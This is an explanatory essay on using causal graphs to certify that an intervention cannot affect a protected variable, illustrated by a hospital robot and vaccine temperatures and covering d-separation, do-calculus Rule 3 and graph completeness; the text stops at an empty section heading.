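# When a causal graph shows that a state cannot affect a protected variable

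## The claim and the premises it needs

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what in a system. It consists of variables connected by arrows, each running from a direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the method to the statistics of the 1920s, above all to the American biologist Sewall Wright. Economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since built on it. Much of their work concerns the size of an effect, such as how much a drug improves the chance of recovery. But a causal graph can also support the claim that one thing has no effect on another. The argument is that if no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, then nothing that happens to X can change Y.

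That argument is attractive when someone has to keep a quantity steady and cannot risk finding out by trial what disturbs it. It uses only the graph's arrows, without experiments or estimates of effect strength. The argument, called the no-influence certificate here, has four premises, and inspecting the graph can settle only one of them.

### Variables, arrows and paths

A hospital robot carries supplies along a corridor. A store room off the corridor has a refrigerator full of vaccines, which spoil if they get too warm. Before the robot acts, it predicts the state of the corridor and must judge whether that state can change the vaccines' temperature. This temperature is the protected variable, the quantity that must not change. One day the robot predicts a corridor at 45°C, and on another day it predicts a flooded corridor. Both are novel states, unlike anything that people or programs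 used to build the robot's graph.

The robot works from a declared graph, which someone has drawn or learned. The declared graph may differ from the true graph, which describes the hospital as it is. The declared graph has five variables.

| Variable | What it records | Direct causes in the graph | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | outdoor heat | none | C, A, V |
| Q | setting of the corridor heater dial | none | C, A |
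| C | corridor temperature | W, Q | A |
| A | load on the air conditioning | C | none |
| V | vaccine temperature (protected) | W | none |

Four arrows connect the variables: W→C, Q→C, C→A and W→V. Hot weather and the heater both warm the corridor, and a warm corridor makes the air conditioning work harder. The refrigerator stands against an outside wall, so its contents warm slightly in hot weather.

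A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way from one variable to another, such as Q→C→A. This path makes the heater dial (Q) an ancestor of the air-conditioning load (A), and the load a descendant of the dial. The corridor (C) and the vaccines (V) are also connected, through C←W→V, but this is not a directed path from C to V because the first arrow points into C, and C is not an ancestor of V.

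Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The dial heats the corridor through a radiator, and an engineer who added the radiator's temperature R to the graph would replace Q→C with Q→R→C. The dial would still be an ancestor of the corridor temperature. The certificate depends only on whether a chain exists, so a coarse graph is sufficient as long as it keeps every connection.

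### Equations and interventions

Behind each arrow stands a structural equation, the rule that fixes a variable's value from its direct causes and from background conditions nobody has recorded. Suppose, with invented numbers and with the background conditions held constant, that the hospital obeys these three:

- C = 21 + 0.2 × (W − 20) + 1.5 × Q
- A = 0.5 × (C − 20) when C is above 20, and otherwise 0
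- V = 5 + 0.05 × (W − 20)

Temperatures are in degrees Celsius and the load is in kilowatts. When it is 30°C outdoors and the dial is at 2, the corridor is at 26°C, the air conditioning draws 3 kilowatts and the vaccines are at 5.5°C.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the usual notation, do(C=45) replaces the equation for C with C = 45 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the two arrows into C. Solving the system again gives an air-conditioning load of 12.5 kilowatts, while the outdoor heat stays at 30°C, the dial at 2 and the vaccines at 5.5°C. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, states the general rule that setting a variable "can affect only the descendants" of that variable in the graph.

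Setting a value differs from observing one. Suppose the robot reads 28°C on the corridor thermometer, with the dial still at 2. By the first equation, it must be 40°C outdoors, so the vaccines must be at 6°C. If a contractor's hot-air blower had instead heated the corridor to 28°C on a 30°C day, the vaccines would have stayed at 5.5°C. Corridor temperature helps to predict vaccine temperature but does not affect it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give a well-known example with the same structure. Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate.

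According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in a suitable way, and it "has no essential connection with human action". So the robot may treat a state of the corridor that nobody brought about as an intervention, provided the cause of that state lies outside the graph and acts only on the corridor. A blower meets this condition, but a heat wave does not, because it acts through W, which has an arrow to V.

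### The certificate

For a state that sets some variables X to values x, and a protected variable Y, the argument runs as follows.

1. The state is a setting of variables in the graph, do(X=x), and it changes nothing else.
2. The declared graph is complete: it leaves out no arrow, and no route through an omitted variable, that would join the state to Y.
3. The arrows of the graph are right at the new values x.
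4. No directed path runs from any variable in X to Y.

Therefore Y would have the same value with the state as without it.

Premise 4 is the only one we can settle by inspecting the graph. The only arrow from C leads to A, and no arrow leaves A, so the search ends after one step. A program can do the same for a graph with thousands of variables. If the state sets several variables, say a hot corridor together with a dead air conditioner, the search has to start from each of them. If the state sets the protected variable itself, the certificate fails immediately. *Causal Inference*, a recent survey by Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), covers that case by defining every variable as its own descendant.

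The other three premises connect the graph to the actual hospital. Pearl's rule about descendants is a theorem about a model in which changing a variable can affect only the variables reachable from it along arrows, so the rule holds for the hospital only to the extent that the model does. Oxford University's lecture notes *Causal Inference* say that anyone who calls a graph causal assumes that real experiments would turn out as the graph implies, and must justify that assumption for each application.

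Premise 1 requires that the state be expressible in the graph's variables and that it leave every other structural equation unchanged. "The corridor is at 45°C" can be written as C = 45, but the graph has no variable for water on the floor, so the robot would have to invent a translation of "The corridor is flooded" before it could search for a path. Wang and colleagues call the second requirement autonomy and point out that real systems do not always meet it. For example, giving a patient a treatment may also change how the patient behaves or how someone measures the outcome. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a tacit assumption that the intervention has no "side effects". Their example is a drug that may work differently on people who are assigned to take it than on people who are forced to take it against their religious objections.

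Premise 2, completeness, concerns the missing arrows. Wang and colleagues define these graphs so that drawing an arrow means a direct effect is possible, while omitting one means asserting that there is none. The conclusion about the vaccines depends entirely on missing arrows, such as those between C and V and between A and V.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because a graph shows no numbers. Each equation holds only under background conditions that its author took for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill, whose equations link the gas knob to the flame and the flame to the meat. The equations omit oxygen but are correct only while there is enough of it. In the hospital, people may have compiled the graph from years in which the corridor never passed 31°C. If so, data from those years can't show whether C has an arrow to V at 45°C.

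If all four premises hold, the certificate rules out a change in every individual case, whatever the background conditions. This is stronger than showing that the average causal effect is zero. That average, which medical statisticians often estimate, is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one, and it can be zero while the treatment helps some patients and harms others. The certificate also does not require the equations, so a robot that does not know how steeply the load rises with corridor temperature can still conclude that the vaccines are unaffected.

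Nobody can check that conclusion directly on a given day, because it compares the vaccines in a corridor at 45°C with the same vaccines at the same moment in an ordinary corridor, and only one of the two will exist. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Repeated experiments can test a claim about averages, but a state that has never occurred has no repetitions, so we have to rely on the premises.

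### Why a path proves nothing

If premises 1 to 3 hold and the graph has no directed path from the state to the protected variable, the state has no influence on that variable. A directed path shows only that influence is possible.

A directed path from one variable to another does not guarantee that changing the first will change the second. In the gas grill, the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter, which is 1 if somebody presses it and 0 if not. A directed path runs from the gas knob through the gas level and the flame to the meat, but turning the knob from low to high leaves the meat raw while nobody presses the igniter. Similarly, the hospital's air conditioning idles below 20°C, so a drop in corridor temperature from 18°C to 15°C does not change the load, although the arrow C→A is correct. Effects along two paths can also cancel exactly.

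Writers differ slightly over what an arrow means. For Wang and colleagues, it means only that one variable may affect another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it means that intervening on the cause would change the effect under at least one setting of the other variables. Even on this stricter definition, that setting may be far from the one the robot faces.

If the robot finds a path from a state to V, then the graph cannot clear that state. For example, in the invented equations, a heat wave that adds ten degrees outdoors warms the vaccines by half a degree. That may be harmless, but to know, the robot needs the equation for V and a judgment about how much warming the vaccines tolerate. A robot that refused every state with a path to V would sometimes refuse unnecessarily, but it would never wrongly clear a state if premises 1 to 3 hold. When protecting vaccines, an unnecessary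 refusal is the less serious error.

### Drawn graphs and learned graphs

How much we should trust premise 2 depends on where the gaps in the graph came from. An engineer may have drawn the graph using the hospital's duct plans, wiring diagrams and the refrigerator's manual, or a program may have learned it from logs of the five variables.

In Pearl's words, a drawn graph "represents the investigator's understanding", and its missing arrows are "negative causal assertions". In his example, a researcher studies how soil fumigants affect oat yield through their effect on eelworms. She draws no arrow from this season's pre-treatment eelworm count to the yield, because she holds that those worms matter only through the conditions that follow treatment. Pearl says that his method takes such assumptions as given and does not test them. The engineer's missing arrow from C to V is also an assumption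 of this kind. It is true if nothing, including heat, air and power, passes from the corridor to the refrigerator, and she can support it by inspecting the building. She may have overlooked something, but she did not infer the missing arrow from a statistical pattern, so her case for it needs no assumption about what statistical patterns mean. A hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that affects both the corridor and the vaccines, would not refute her, because it adds no chain of arrows from the corridor to the vaccines.

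A program can also learn the graph from data. It finds, say, that corridor and vaccine temperatures are statistically independent among days with the same outdoor heat, and so leaves out the arrow between them. This step assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the true graph rather than effects that happen to cancel. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, sets out what else the method needs. One requirement is the causal Markov condition, roughly the converse of faithfulness, under which separation in the true graph (called d-separation) implies independence in the data. Another is an account of hidden common causes, the simplest being to assume that no unrecorded variable directly affects two recorded ones.

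Even if all of this holds, data may fit several graphs. Suppose the logs contain only W, C and V. The pattern just described fits the correct graph, C←W→V, but it fits V→W→C and C→W→V equally well. In C→W→V, the corridor heats the outdoors and the outdoors heats the vaccines, so C is an ancestor of V and the certificate fails. We need common sense to rule out that graph, because the logs are consistent with it.

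Recording the heater dial as well would settle whether C can affect V. The dial and the weather are independent overall but become dependent among days with the same corridor temperature, since a warm corridor with the dial at zero suggests hot weather. Under the assumptions above, only arrows from both Q and W into C produce that pattern. Two graphs still fit the logs of all five variables, one with W→V and one with V→W. Neither contains a directed path from C to V, so the program can issue the certificate for C without knowing which graph is right. Spirtes asks that a learning method return the whole set of graphs that fit, because graphs that imply the same passive observations can imply different effects of interventions. A robot with a learned graph should therefore search every graph in that set for a directed path from the state to the protected variable.

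In many graphs, people supply what they know about the direction of some arrows and a program fills in the rest, so the label "drawn" or "learned" applies to each missing arrow separately. For the corridor at 45°C, it matters whether the arrow from C to V is missing because an engineer traced the ducts or because a program found no dependence in the logs.

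## Which graph test shows no influence

A program that learns a graph from logs works with statistical independence, which has its own graph test, called d-separation. The no-influence certificate instead searches for a directed path. Both tests look for something missing between two variables, so it is easy to use the wrong one. They give different results for the hospital corridor, and in some other buildings a robot that relied on d-separation would approve a state that spoils the vaccines.

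### Chains, forks and colliders

d-separation deals with undirected paths, which are chains of arrows that we may follow in either direction. C←W→V is an undirected path between corridor temperature and vaccine temperature. Whether knowing the variable at one end helps to predict the variable at the other depends on the variables in between, and on which of those we already know. A path can pass through a variable in three ways.

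In the chain Q→C→A, the heater dial setting (Q) helps predict the load on the air conditioning (A), but it adds nothing to the prediction once we know the corridor temperature (C).

C←W→V is a fork. A warm corridor suggests hot weather and therefore warm vaccines. Once we know the outdoor temperature, the corridor thermometer no longer helps us predict the vaccines' temperature.

Q→C←W is a collider, because two arrows meet at C. It behaves the opposite way, so the dial and the weather become informative about each other only once we know the corridor temperature. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, repeat Pearl's example of a car that will not start. Battery charge and fuel level are independent, but once the car has failed to start, finding the battery charged makes an empty tank more likely. Knowing a descendant of the collider has a similar effect. The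 air-conditioning load depends on the corridor temperature, so a heavy load with the dial at zero suggests hot weather.

Spirtes and colleagues compare an undirected path to a pipe and the variables along it to valves. The middle variable of a chain or fork is an open valve, and knowing its value closes it. A collider is a closed valve, and knowing its value or that of any of its descendants opens it. One closed valve blocks the pipe, so a set of known variables S d-separates X from Y if every undirected path between them has at least one closed valve. If this holds when S is empty, X and Y are d-separated given nothing.

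The heater dial and the vaccines show how the test works. The only undirected path between them is Q→C←W→V. If we know none of the variables, the collider at C blocks the path. If we know C, the path opens, since a low dial setting in a warm corridor suggests hot weather, which suggests warm vaccines. If we also know W, the path closes at W.

### The causal Markov condition

The causal Markov condition connects the causal graph to data. As Spirtes and colleagues state it, once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of every other variable except its descendants. In the vaccine example, this means that among days with the same outdoor heat, vaccine temperature is independent of the dial, the corridor and the air conditioning.

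Applying the condition to each variable gives a short list of independences, which imply others by the rules of probability. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that in a graph without loops, d-separation identifies exactly the independences that follow from this list. The condition is therefore equivalent to requiring that X and Y be statistically independent given S whenever S d-separates them in the true graph.

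Spirtes and colleagues prove that the condition must hold if each variable is fixed by its recorded and unrecorded causes together, and the unrecorded causes are independent of one another. It can fail when the unrecorded causes are not independent. Spirtes and colleagues quote an example that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1903. Suppose that half of all fathers and sons have some trait, that a tenth of all mothers and daughters have it, and that nobody inherits it. If we pool equal numbers of father-son and mother-daughter records, 30 percent of all offspring have the trait, but 43 percent of the offspring of parents with the trait have it. A graph with one variable for the parent, one for the child and no arrow between them would correctly show that the trait is not inherited, but it would violate the condition because it omits which set of records each pair came from.

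The condition also lets us calculate the probability of any complete combination of values by multiplying the probability of each variable's value given the values of its direct causes.

### Seeing a hot corridor and setting one

Suppose we reduce three of the hospital's variables to yes or no. W = 1 means the day is hot, C = 1 means the corridor is hot, and V = 1 means the vaccines are too warm. Half of all days are hot. The corridor is hot on 80 percent of hot days and 20 percent of other days. The vaccines are too warm on 10 percent of hot days and 2 percent of other days. On average, 1,000 days divide as follows.

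| | Hot days | Other days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot corridor | 400, vaccines too warm on 40 | 100, too warm on 2 | 500, too warm on 42 |
| Ordinary corridor | 100, too warm on 10 | 400, too warm on 8 | 500, too warm on 18 |
| Total | 500, too warm on 50 | 500, too warm on 10 | 1,000, too warm on 60 |

A robot that sees a hot corridor should put the chance of warm vaccines at 42 in 500, or 0.084. When the corridor is ordinary, the chance is 0.036, and over all days it is 0.06.

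Now suppose that a contractor's blower heats the corridor every day, whatever the weather. There are still 500 hot days, with warm vaccines on 50 of them, and 500 other days, with warm vaccines on 10. The chance is 0.06, exactly what it was without the blower. In symbols, the probability of a combination was P(w) × P(c | w) × P(v | w). Pearl's formula for an intervention drops the factor for the variable that we set, here P(c | w), because the weather no longer decides whether the corridor is hot. What remains is

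P(V=1 | do(C=1)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06.

Setting C = 0 also gives 0.06. The difference between 0.084 and 0.06 arises only because a hot corridor is evidence about the weather.

### Three tests compared

C and V are not d-separated given the empty set, because the fork at W is open. A robot that required this separation would refuse to clear the hot corridor, even though heating the corridor does not affect the vaccines.

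This mistake is at least on the side of caution. A directed path contains no colliders, so it is open when we condition on nothing. If two variables are d-separated given nothing, there can be no directed path between them. But d-separation also requires that no third variable be an ancestor of both. The heater dial and the vaccines pass this test, but few other pairs would in a building where the weather affects most things.

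Testing for separation given other variables can miss a real influence. Suppose the air conditioning and the refrigerator in an underground store room, which the weather does not reach, share an electrical circuit. A hot corridor (C) raises the air-conditioning load (A), and a heavy load leaves the refrigerator short of power, which can let the vaccines get too warm (V). The graph is therefore C→A→V. Suppose also that the load is heavy 90 percent of the time when the corridor is hot and 10 percent of the time when it is not, and that the vaccines get too warm in 10 percent of cases under a heavy load and 2 percent otherwise.

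In this graph, A d-separates C from V. Once we know that the load is heavy, the risk to the vaccines is 0.10 whether the corridor is hot or not. But setting the corridor to hot gives a risk of 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.092, and setting it to ordinary gives 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.028. A hot corridor therefore more than triples the risk. It does so through the load, so the corridor doesn't help predict the risk once we know the load. A robot that mistook this separation for a lack of influence would wrongly treat the hot corridor as safe for the vaccines.

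The graph does support a narrower claim about the underground store. If an engineer fits a device that holds the load at a fixed level, changing the corridor temperature does not affect the vaccines. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, study claims of this kind, in which changing X does not affect Y while someone holds certain other variables fixed. The graph test for such a claim is whether every directed path from X to Y passes through one of the fixed variables. Measuring the load is not enough, because it can still change with the corridor temperature.

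A more basic reason d-separation cannot replace the path test is that influence has a direction and d-separation does not. If S d-separates X from Y, it also d-separates Y from X. Galles and Pearl use the example of a garden sprinkler. A running sprinkler and wet pavement are each evidence of the other, but turning on the sprinkler wets the pavement, while pouring water on the pavement does not affect the sprinkler. In the hospital example, an arrow runs from W to V, so no set of other variables can d-separate them. Warming the vaccines still does not warm the weather, and the path test shows this because no arrow leaves V.

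### The proof by substitution

Proving that a missing directed path rules out influence takes only algebra. Galles and Pearl give the proof for structural equations in general, and the hospital's equations illustrate it.

The equation for the vaccines was V = 5 + 0.05 × (W − 20). Nothing in the graph causes W, so the background conditions set its value, and we can substitute that value into the equation. This expresses V entirely in terms of background conditions, without C.

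The air-conditioning load gives a different result. Above 20°C, A = 0.5 × (C − 20). Replacing C with its own equation gives A = 0.5 + 0.1 × (W − 20) + 0.75 × Q. C, W and Q are all ancestors of A. Substitution follows the arrows backwards, so it can introduce only ancestors.

For the general proof, let u be a complete description of the background conditions, and suppose there is no directed path from X to Y.

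1. Write down the structural equation for Y. It contains Y's direct causes and u. A directed path of one arrow runs from each direct cause to Y.
2. Pick any variable in the expression other than X and replace it with its own structural equation. This brings in that variable's direct causes. Each of them has an arrow to a variable that already had a directed path to Y, so each has a directed path to Y as well.
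3. Repeat. The graph has finitely many variables and no loops, so the process ends, and the expression then contains nothing except u and possibly X.
4. If X were in the expression, a directed path would run from X to Y, by steps 1 and 2. There is no such path, so X never appeared at any stage. We have written Y as a function of the background conditions alone, Y = g(u).
5. The intervention do(X=x) replaces X's equation and leaves the others as they were. Since X never appeared, we never used its equation. The same substitutions after the intervention therefore give the same function g.

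So for every u and every x, Y has the value g(u) with or without the intervention. By premises 1 to 3, this result also applies to the hospital.

The argument does not use probability, so it holds however likely each background condition is and whether or not several of them tend to occur together. The proof also does not assume the causal Markov condition or faithfulness, which are needed to infer the graph from data or to calculate probabilities with it.

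Galles and Pearl also allow graphs with loops, as long as the equations have exactly one solution for each u, both before and after any intervention. The hospital example would be more realistic with a loop, because the corridor's temperature affects how hard the air conditioning runs, and the air conditioning cools the corridor. If each kilowatt of load lowers the corridor temperature by one degree, then on a 30°C day with the dial at 2, the equations become C = 26 − A and A = 0.5 × (C − 20). Their only solution is a corridor temperature of 24°C and a load of 2 kilowatts.

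If the graph has loops, substitution may never end, but we can treat Y and all its ancestors as one block. The block's equations contain only its own variables and u. If X is not in the block, setting X changes none of these equations, so the block's one solution stays the same. In the hospital example, the block for the vaccines contains only W and V, so the loop between C and A does not affect the certificate.

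Requiring a single solution excludes some systems. Galles and Pearl give the example of two variables, each of which is on if the other is on or if an outside signal is on. When the signal is off, "both on" and "both off" each satisfy the equations. The background conditions then do not determine the system's state, so the claim that Y "would have the same value" has no definite meaning until we add something to the model, such as the system's previous state.

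### The same result as Rule 3

In his 1995 paper, Pearl reaches a closely related conclusion through probabilities. He introduces three rules, now known as the do-calculus, for turning statements about interventions into statements about observed probabilities. Their main use is to work out the size of an effect without an experiment. Pearl left open whether the rules were enough for every case where this is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus*, two pairs of researchers independently proved in 2006 that they are.

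Rule 3 gives the condition for removing an intervention from a formula. In the simplest case, we delete every arrow into X. If X and Y are then d-separated without conditioning on any variables, P(Y | do(X=x)) = P(Y).

For the corridor, we delete W→C and Q→C. The only arrow left at C goes to A, and no undirected path joins C to V, so setting the corridor temperature does not change the probabilities for the vaccines. In the underground store, C has no incoming arrows to delete and the path C→A→V is open, so the rule does not apply.

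This test always agrees with the search for a directed path. After the deletion, every undirected path from X begins with an arrow that leaves X. If all the later arrows point the same way, the path is directed and open. Otherwise, some later arrow points back toward X, and the first one that does meets the arrow before it at a collider, which closes the path. So X and Y are d-separated in the trimmed graph exactly when no directed path runs from X to Y. Plain d-separation has no direction, but the deletion gives the test one by treating X and Y differently.

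The full rule also allows for other interventions and for observations, and observations complicate it. Suppose the air conditioning runs hard (A = 1) exactly when the corridor is hot. A robot that sees A = 1 can infer that the corridor is hot, which is evidence about the weather, so it should put the risk to the vaccines at 0.084. If the blower heated the corridor, the air conditioning also runs hard, but this is not evidence about the weather, and the risk is 0.06. So P(V=1 | do(C=1), A=1) differs from P(V=1 | A=1), even though setting C has no effect on V.

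Rule 3 handles this by deleting the arrows into X only if X is not an ancestor of any variable we observe. C is an ancestor of A, so the arrows W→C and Q→C stay, the fork at W remains open, and we cannot remove the intervention. The blower only makes the load useless as evidence about the weather; it does not affect the vaccines. A robot checking whether a state can change V should therefore leave out observations of anything downstream of that state.

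The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an equivalent version that some people find easier to use. We add to the graph a variable I with a single arrow to X. When I is "off", X follows its usual causes, and at any other setting X takes the value of I. We check whether I and Y are d-separated instead of deleting arrows. For the corridor, the path is I→C←W→V, and the collider at C blocks it. Stephen Fienberg, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes point out in the discussion printed with Pearl's paper that representing interventions this way lets us derive Rule 3 from the causal Markov condition alone, without assuming faithfulness.

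In practice, a robot uses the same test whether Rule 3 or substitution justifies it. The substitution proof shows that Y itself stays the same, whereas Rule 3 shows only that the probabilities for Y stay the same.

### Average, distribution and single case

"No effect" can mean that the average of Y, its whole distribution, or its value in each individual case stays the same. A vaccine that changes neither the average nor the distribution could still help some people and harm others.

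An unchanged average is the weakest of these tests for no influence, because opposite effects can cancel. A state that leaves half the batches at 1°C and half at 9°C gives the same average temperature as one that keeps them all at 5°C.

Checking the whole distribution would catch this. Galles and Pearl call X probabilistically causally irrelevant to Y if the probability of every value of Y is the same whichever value we set X to. Like their other definitions, this one can include variables held fixed.

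The definition compares one setting of X with another, not with leaving X alone, and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a damper in the store room's ventilation takes position 0 or 1 according to the wind's direction, each direction is equally common, and the vaccines stay cool exactly when the damper matches the wind. Left alone, the damper always matches. Jammed in either position, it matches half the time. Switching between the jammed positions doesn't change the probabilities, so the damper counts as irrelevant under this definition. But jamming it at all lowers the chance of cool vaccines from 1 to 0.5. Galles and Pearl give an example with this structure and note that "controlling X has no effect" is a stronger claim than their definition makes. The certificate supports the stronger claim because it compares the state with its absence.

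Changing a variable X can change Y in every case without changing the distribution of Y. For example, let Z be a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y = X xor Z, which is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1 and 0 otherwise. Y equals Z if we set X to 0, and 1 − Z if we set X to 1. Y is 1 with probability 0.5 in both cases, even though changing X changes Y for any given toss.

For the vaccines, suppose a refrigerator has two shelves and a nurse tosses a coin to decide where each batch goes. Z = 1 is the upper shelf. In an ordinary corridor (X = 0) the upper shelf gets too warm, and in a hot corridor (X = 1) the lower one does. Half of all batches spoil either way, so researchers who tested a thousand batches in each kind of corridor would find about 500 spoiled in both. They might report that the corridor has no effect, even though each batch would have had the opposite outcome on the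 same shelf in the other kind of corridor.

The path test gives the correct result here, because X appears in the equation for Y and the graph therefore has an arrow X→Y. But a researcher who ran the trial without recording the shelves might leave out the arrow because the numbers matched. That graph would be right about distributions but wrong about single batches, so a certificate based on it would support only the claim about distributions.

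Galles and Pearl's second definition, which they call deterministic, covers the single case. X is causally irrelevant to Y if, for every background condition u, Y has the same value whatever value we set X to. This must remain true when we hold any other variables at any values. That requirement matters when influences offset one another. Suppose a hot corridor warms the refrigerator by half a degree and also starts a fan that cools it by half a degree. As long as the fan works, the corridor's heat doesn't change the vaccines. The corridor is still relevant to them by the deterministic definition, because keeping the fan off would reveal the corridor's influence.

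If there is no directed path from X to Y, X is irrelevant to Y in this demanding sense. By the substitution proof, X does not enter into Y for any u. This remains true when we hold other variables fixed, because doing so only deletes arrows from the graph, and deleting arrows cannot create a directed path. Changing X also leaves the distribution and average of Y unchanged, because Y stays the same in every case from which we would calculate them.

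The certificate uses only the list of variables in each equation, which is much less than claims about single cases are usually thought to need. In the discussion of Pearl's paper, the statistician Philip Dawid considers whether a father's exposure to radiation at work caused his child's leukaemia. Answering this means knowing what would have happened to that child without the exposure. Dawid argues that probabilities are not enough and that we would need to break the mechanism down into essentially deterministic parts, which he considers out of reach in most branches of science.

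### States that set several variables

If a state sets several variables, searching from each in turn is enough, because the same substitution proof applies. If none of them has a directed path to V, none ever appears in the expression for V.

The same reasoning fails for distributions. Let Y = X xor Z again, but suppose X and Z are both fair coins when left alone. Setting only X leaves Y at 50–50, and so does setting only Z. Testing each change separately would therefore find no effect on Y's distribution, even though setting both variables determines Y. For example, if we set X = 1 and Z = 0, Y is certain to be 1.

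A trial can also show no influence from a combined state even though one of its parts, occurring alone, would determine the protected variable. Galles and Pearl construct a case in which Y depends on X, a second variable and a hidden coin flip that the second variable normally copies. If we set only X, the coin flip and its copy cancel out, and Y always equals X. If we set both variables, the second variable no longer copies the coin flip, and Y comes out at 50–50 whatever values we choose.

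These cases are why Galles and Pearl found only two general laws for irrelevance in distribution. Under one, if X does not affect two variables jointly, it does not affect either of them separately. Under the other, if X does not affect Y while a second variable W is held fixed, and W does not affect Y while X is held fixed, then setting both X and W does not affect Y. In their example, experiments on rats have shown that diet has no effect on tumour growth while exercise is constant, and that exercise has none while diet is constant. Researchers might want to conclude that changing the diet alone, and letting the rats exercise as they like, has no effect either. For distributions they cannot, because the laws cover only the case in which they control both diet and exercise.

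Deterministic irrelevance obeys five laws, and the rat researchers' conclusion does follow from them. One of the additional laws is that if setting two variables together cannot affect Y, neither can setting one of them. Another is that if X is irrelevant to Y, it remains irrelevant when we hold further variables fixed. This second law also justifies the robot's method. If C and A are each irrelevant to V, then each remains irrelevant with the other held fixed, so the two together are irrelevant.

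Directed paths obey the same five laws and a sixth, transitivity. If a directed path runs from X to W and another from W to Y, then one runs from X to Y. Influence is not always transitive. In one of Galles and Pearl's examples, X is 0 or 1, W equals X plus twice a hidden coin (also 0 or 1), and Y indicates whether W is greater than 1. X changes W, and W can change Y, but Y depends only on the coin, so X does not influence Y despite the directed path from X to Y.

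Bonet (2001), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, added laws to obtain a complete set for models without loops, so every valid inference about irrelevance in such models follows from that set. He also reached the certificate's conclusion from a full and consistent list of statements about which variables influence which, rather than from equations. He used the list to draw a graph in which each variable's direct causes are the smallest group that, when held fixed, shields it from all the others. He then proved that if X influences Y according to the list, the graph contains a directed path from X to Y.

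The members of a state can be tested one at a time, so the robot can search backwards from V once and keep the list of V's ancestors instead of running a new search for each state. In the declared graph, that list contains only W, so any state that sets neither W nor V meets premise 4.

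## Completeness: what each missing arrow asserts

The vaccines have only one ancestor in the declared graph because nobody drew an arrow into W or a second arrow into V. We can count the arrows that must have been correctly left out for the hot corridor's certificate to hold.

### Counting the arrows that must be absent

Let D contain the state's variable and all its descendants, and let B contain the protected variable and all its ancestors. If no directed path runs from the state to the protected variable, D and B have no members in common and no arrow runs from D to B. If the true graph does have an arrow from some d in D to some b in B, that arrow completes a path from the state to the protected variable, and the certificate fails. Any one of these |D| × |B| possible arrows would be enough to make it fail.

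For the corridor, D contains C and A, and B contains V and W. The four arrows are C→V, A→V, C→W and A→W. The last two would mean that the corridor or its air conditioning changes the weather, which is physically impossible. But an air conditioner pumps heat out of the building, and if its outdoor unit stands beside the wall behind the refrigerator, it may warm the vaccines even when the weather has not changed. That route counts as A→V, provided that W records the weather and not the air next to that wall.

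The number grows quickly in larger graphs. If D has ten members and B has eight, 80 arrows must be rightly absent. If each omission independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 80 are correct is 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take an error rate of about 1 in 1,560 for each arrow.

The 45 percent is an upper limit, because chains of omitted arrows can also connect D to B. In the hospital, the heater dial Q is in neither set. If nurses turn the dial down when the corridor is hot, and the heater shares a circuit with the refrigerator, the true graph contains C→Q→V. (The first arrow creates a loop with Q→C, which the path test can handle if the equations still have a single solution.) Suppose the larger graph has twelve variables outside both sets. Each provides a two-arrow route with probability (1 − 0.99^10) × (1 − 0.99^8),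 or about 0.7 percent. Together they reduce the 45 percent to 41, and longer chains reduce it a little more.

These figures don't measure the error rate of real graphs. Errors also tend to come in groups, since an engineer who forgets the electricity supply forgets every arrow that depends on it. If each of the 80 arrows has a 1 percent chance of error and the errors may be dependent, the chance that none is wrong could be anywhere from 20 percent, if no two errors occur together, to 99 percent, if they always occur together. The number of missing arrows also depends on how finely the engineer divides the system. Replacing the refrigerator with ten variables for its parts adds many missing arrows without making the building more dangerous. The list of pairs is more useful than the percentage because the engineer can write down what prevents a direct effect in each pair.

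### Why doubtful arrows belong in the graph

Adding an arrow can create a directed path but cannot remove one, so it can only take certificates away. A declared graph that contains every arrow of the true graph will never wrongly meet premise 4, even if it also contains mistaken arrows. An engineer who is unsure whether the corridor warms the refrigerator should therefore draw C→V and accept that the robot will refuse some harmless states.

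Medical researchers use causal graphs mainly to decide which variables to adjust for when they estimate an effect, but they receive some of the same advice. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, recommend assuming an arrow between any two variables unless there is a good reason to omit it. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, gives similar advice for programs that learn graphs. A false arrow wastes money when scientists are looking for causes to follow up in experiments, but wrongly removing an arrow is the greater risk when they will base further conclusions on the graph, so he argues that they should then prefer graphs with more arrows.

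Published causal graphs omit many possible arrows. Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs, 144 of which made a graph available. The median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. A graph with 12 variables can have up to 66 arrows without forming a loop, so one with 29 omits 37. Only four of the 144 graphs contained every possible arrow. Eight came with citations supporting arrows the researchers had drawn. The reviewers consider such citations arguably unnecessary because omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one.

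If the graph includes every possible arrow, each variable affects all later ones, so the robot can clear a state only if the protected variable comes earlier in the order. Before the robot can clear any other state, someone has to justify leaving arrows out. For the vaccines, that means pointing to something physical, such as an insulated wall or a separate circuit.

### Omitted intermediate variables

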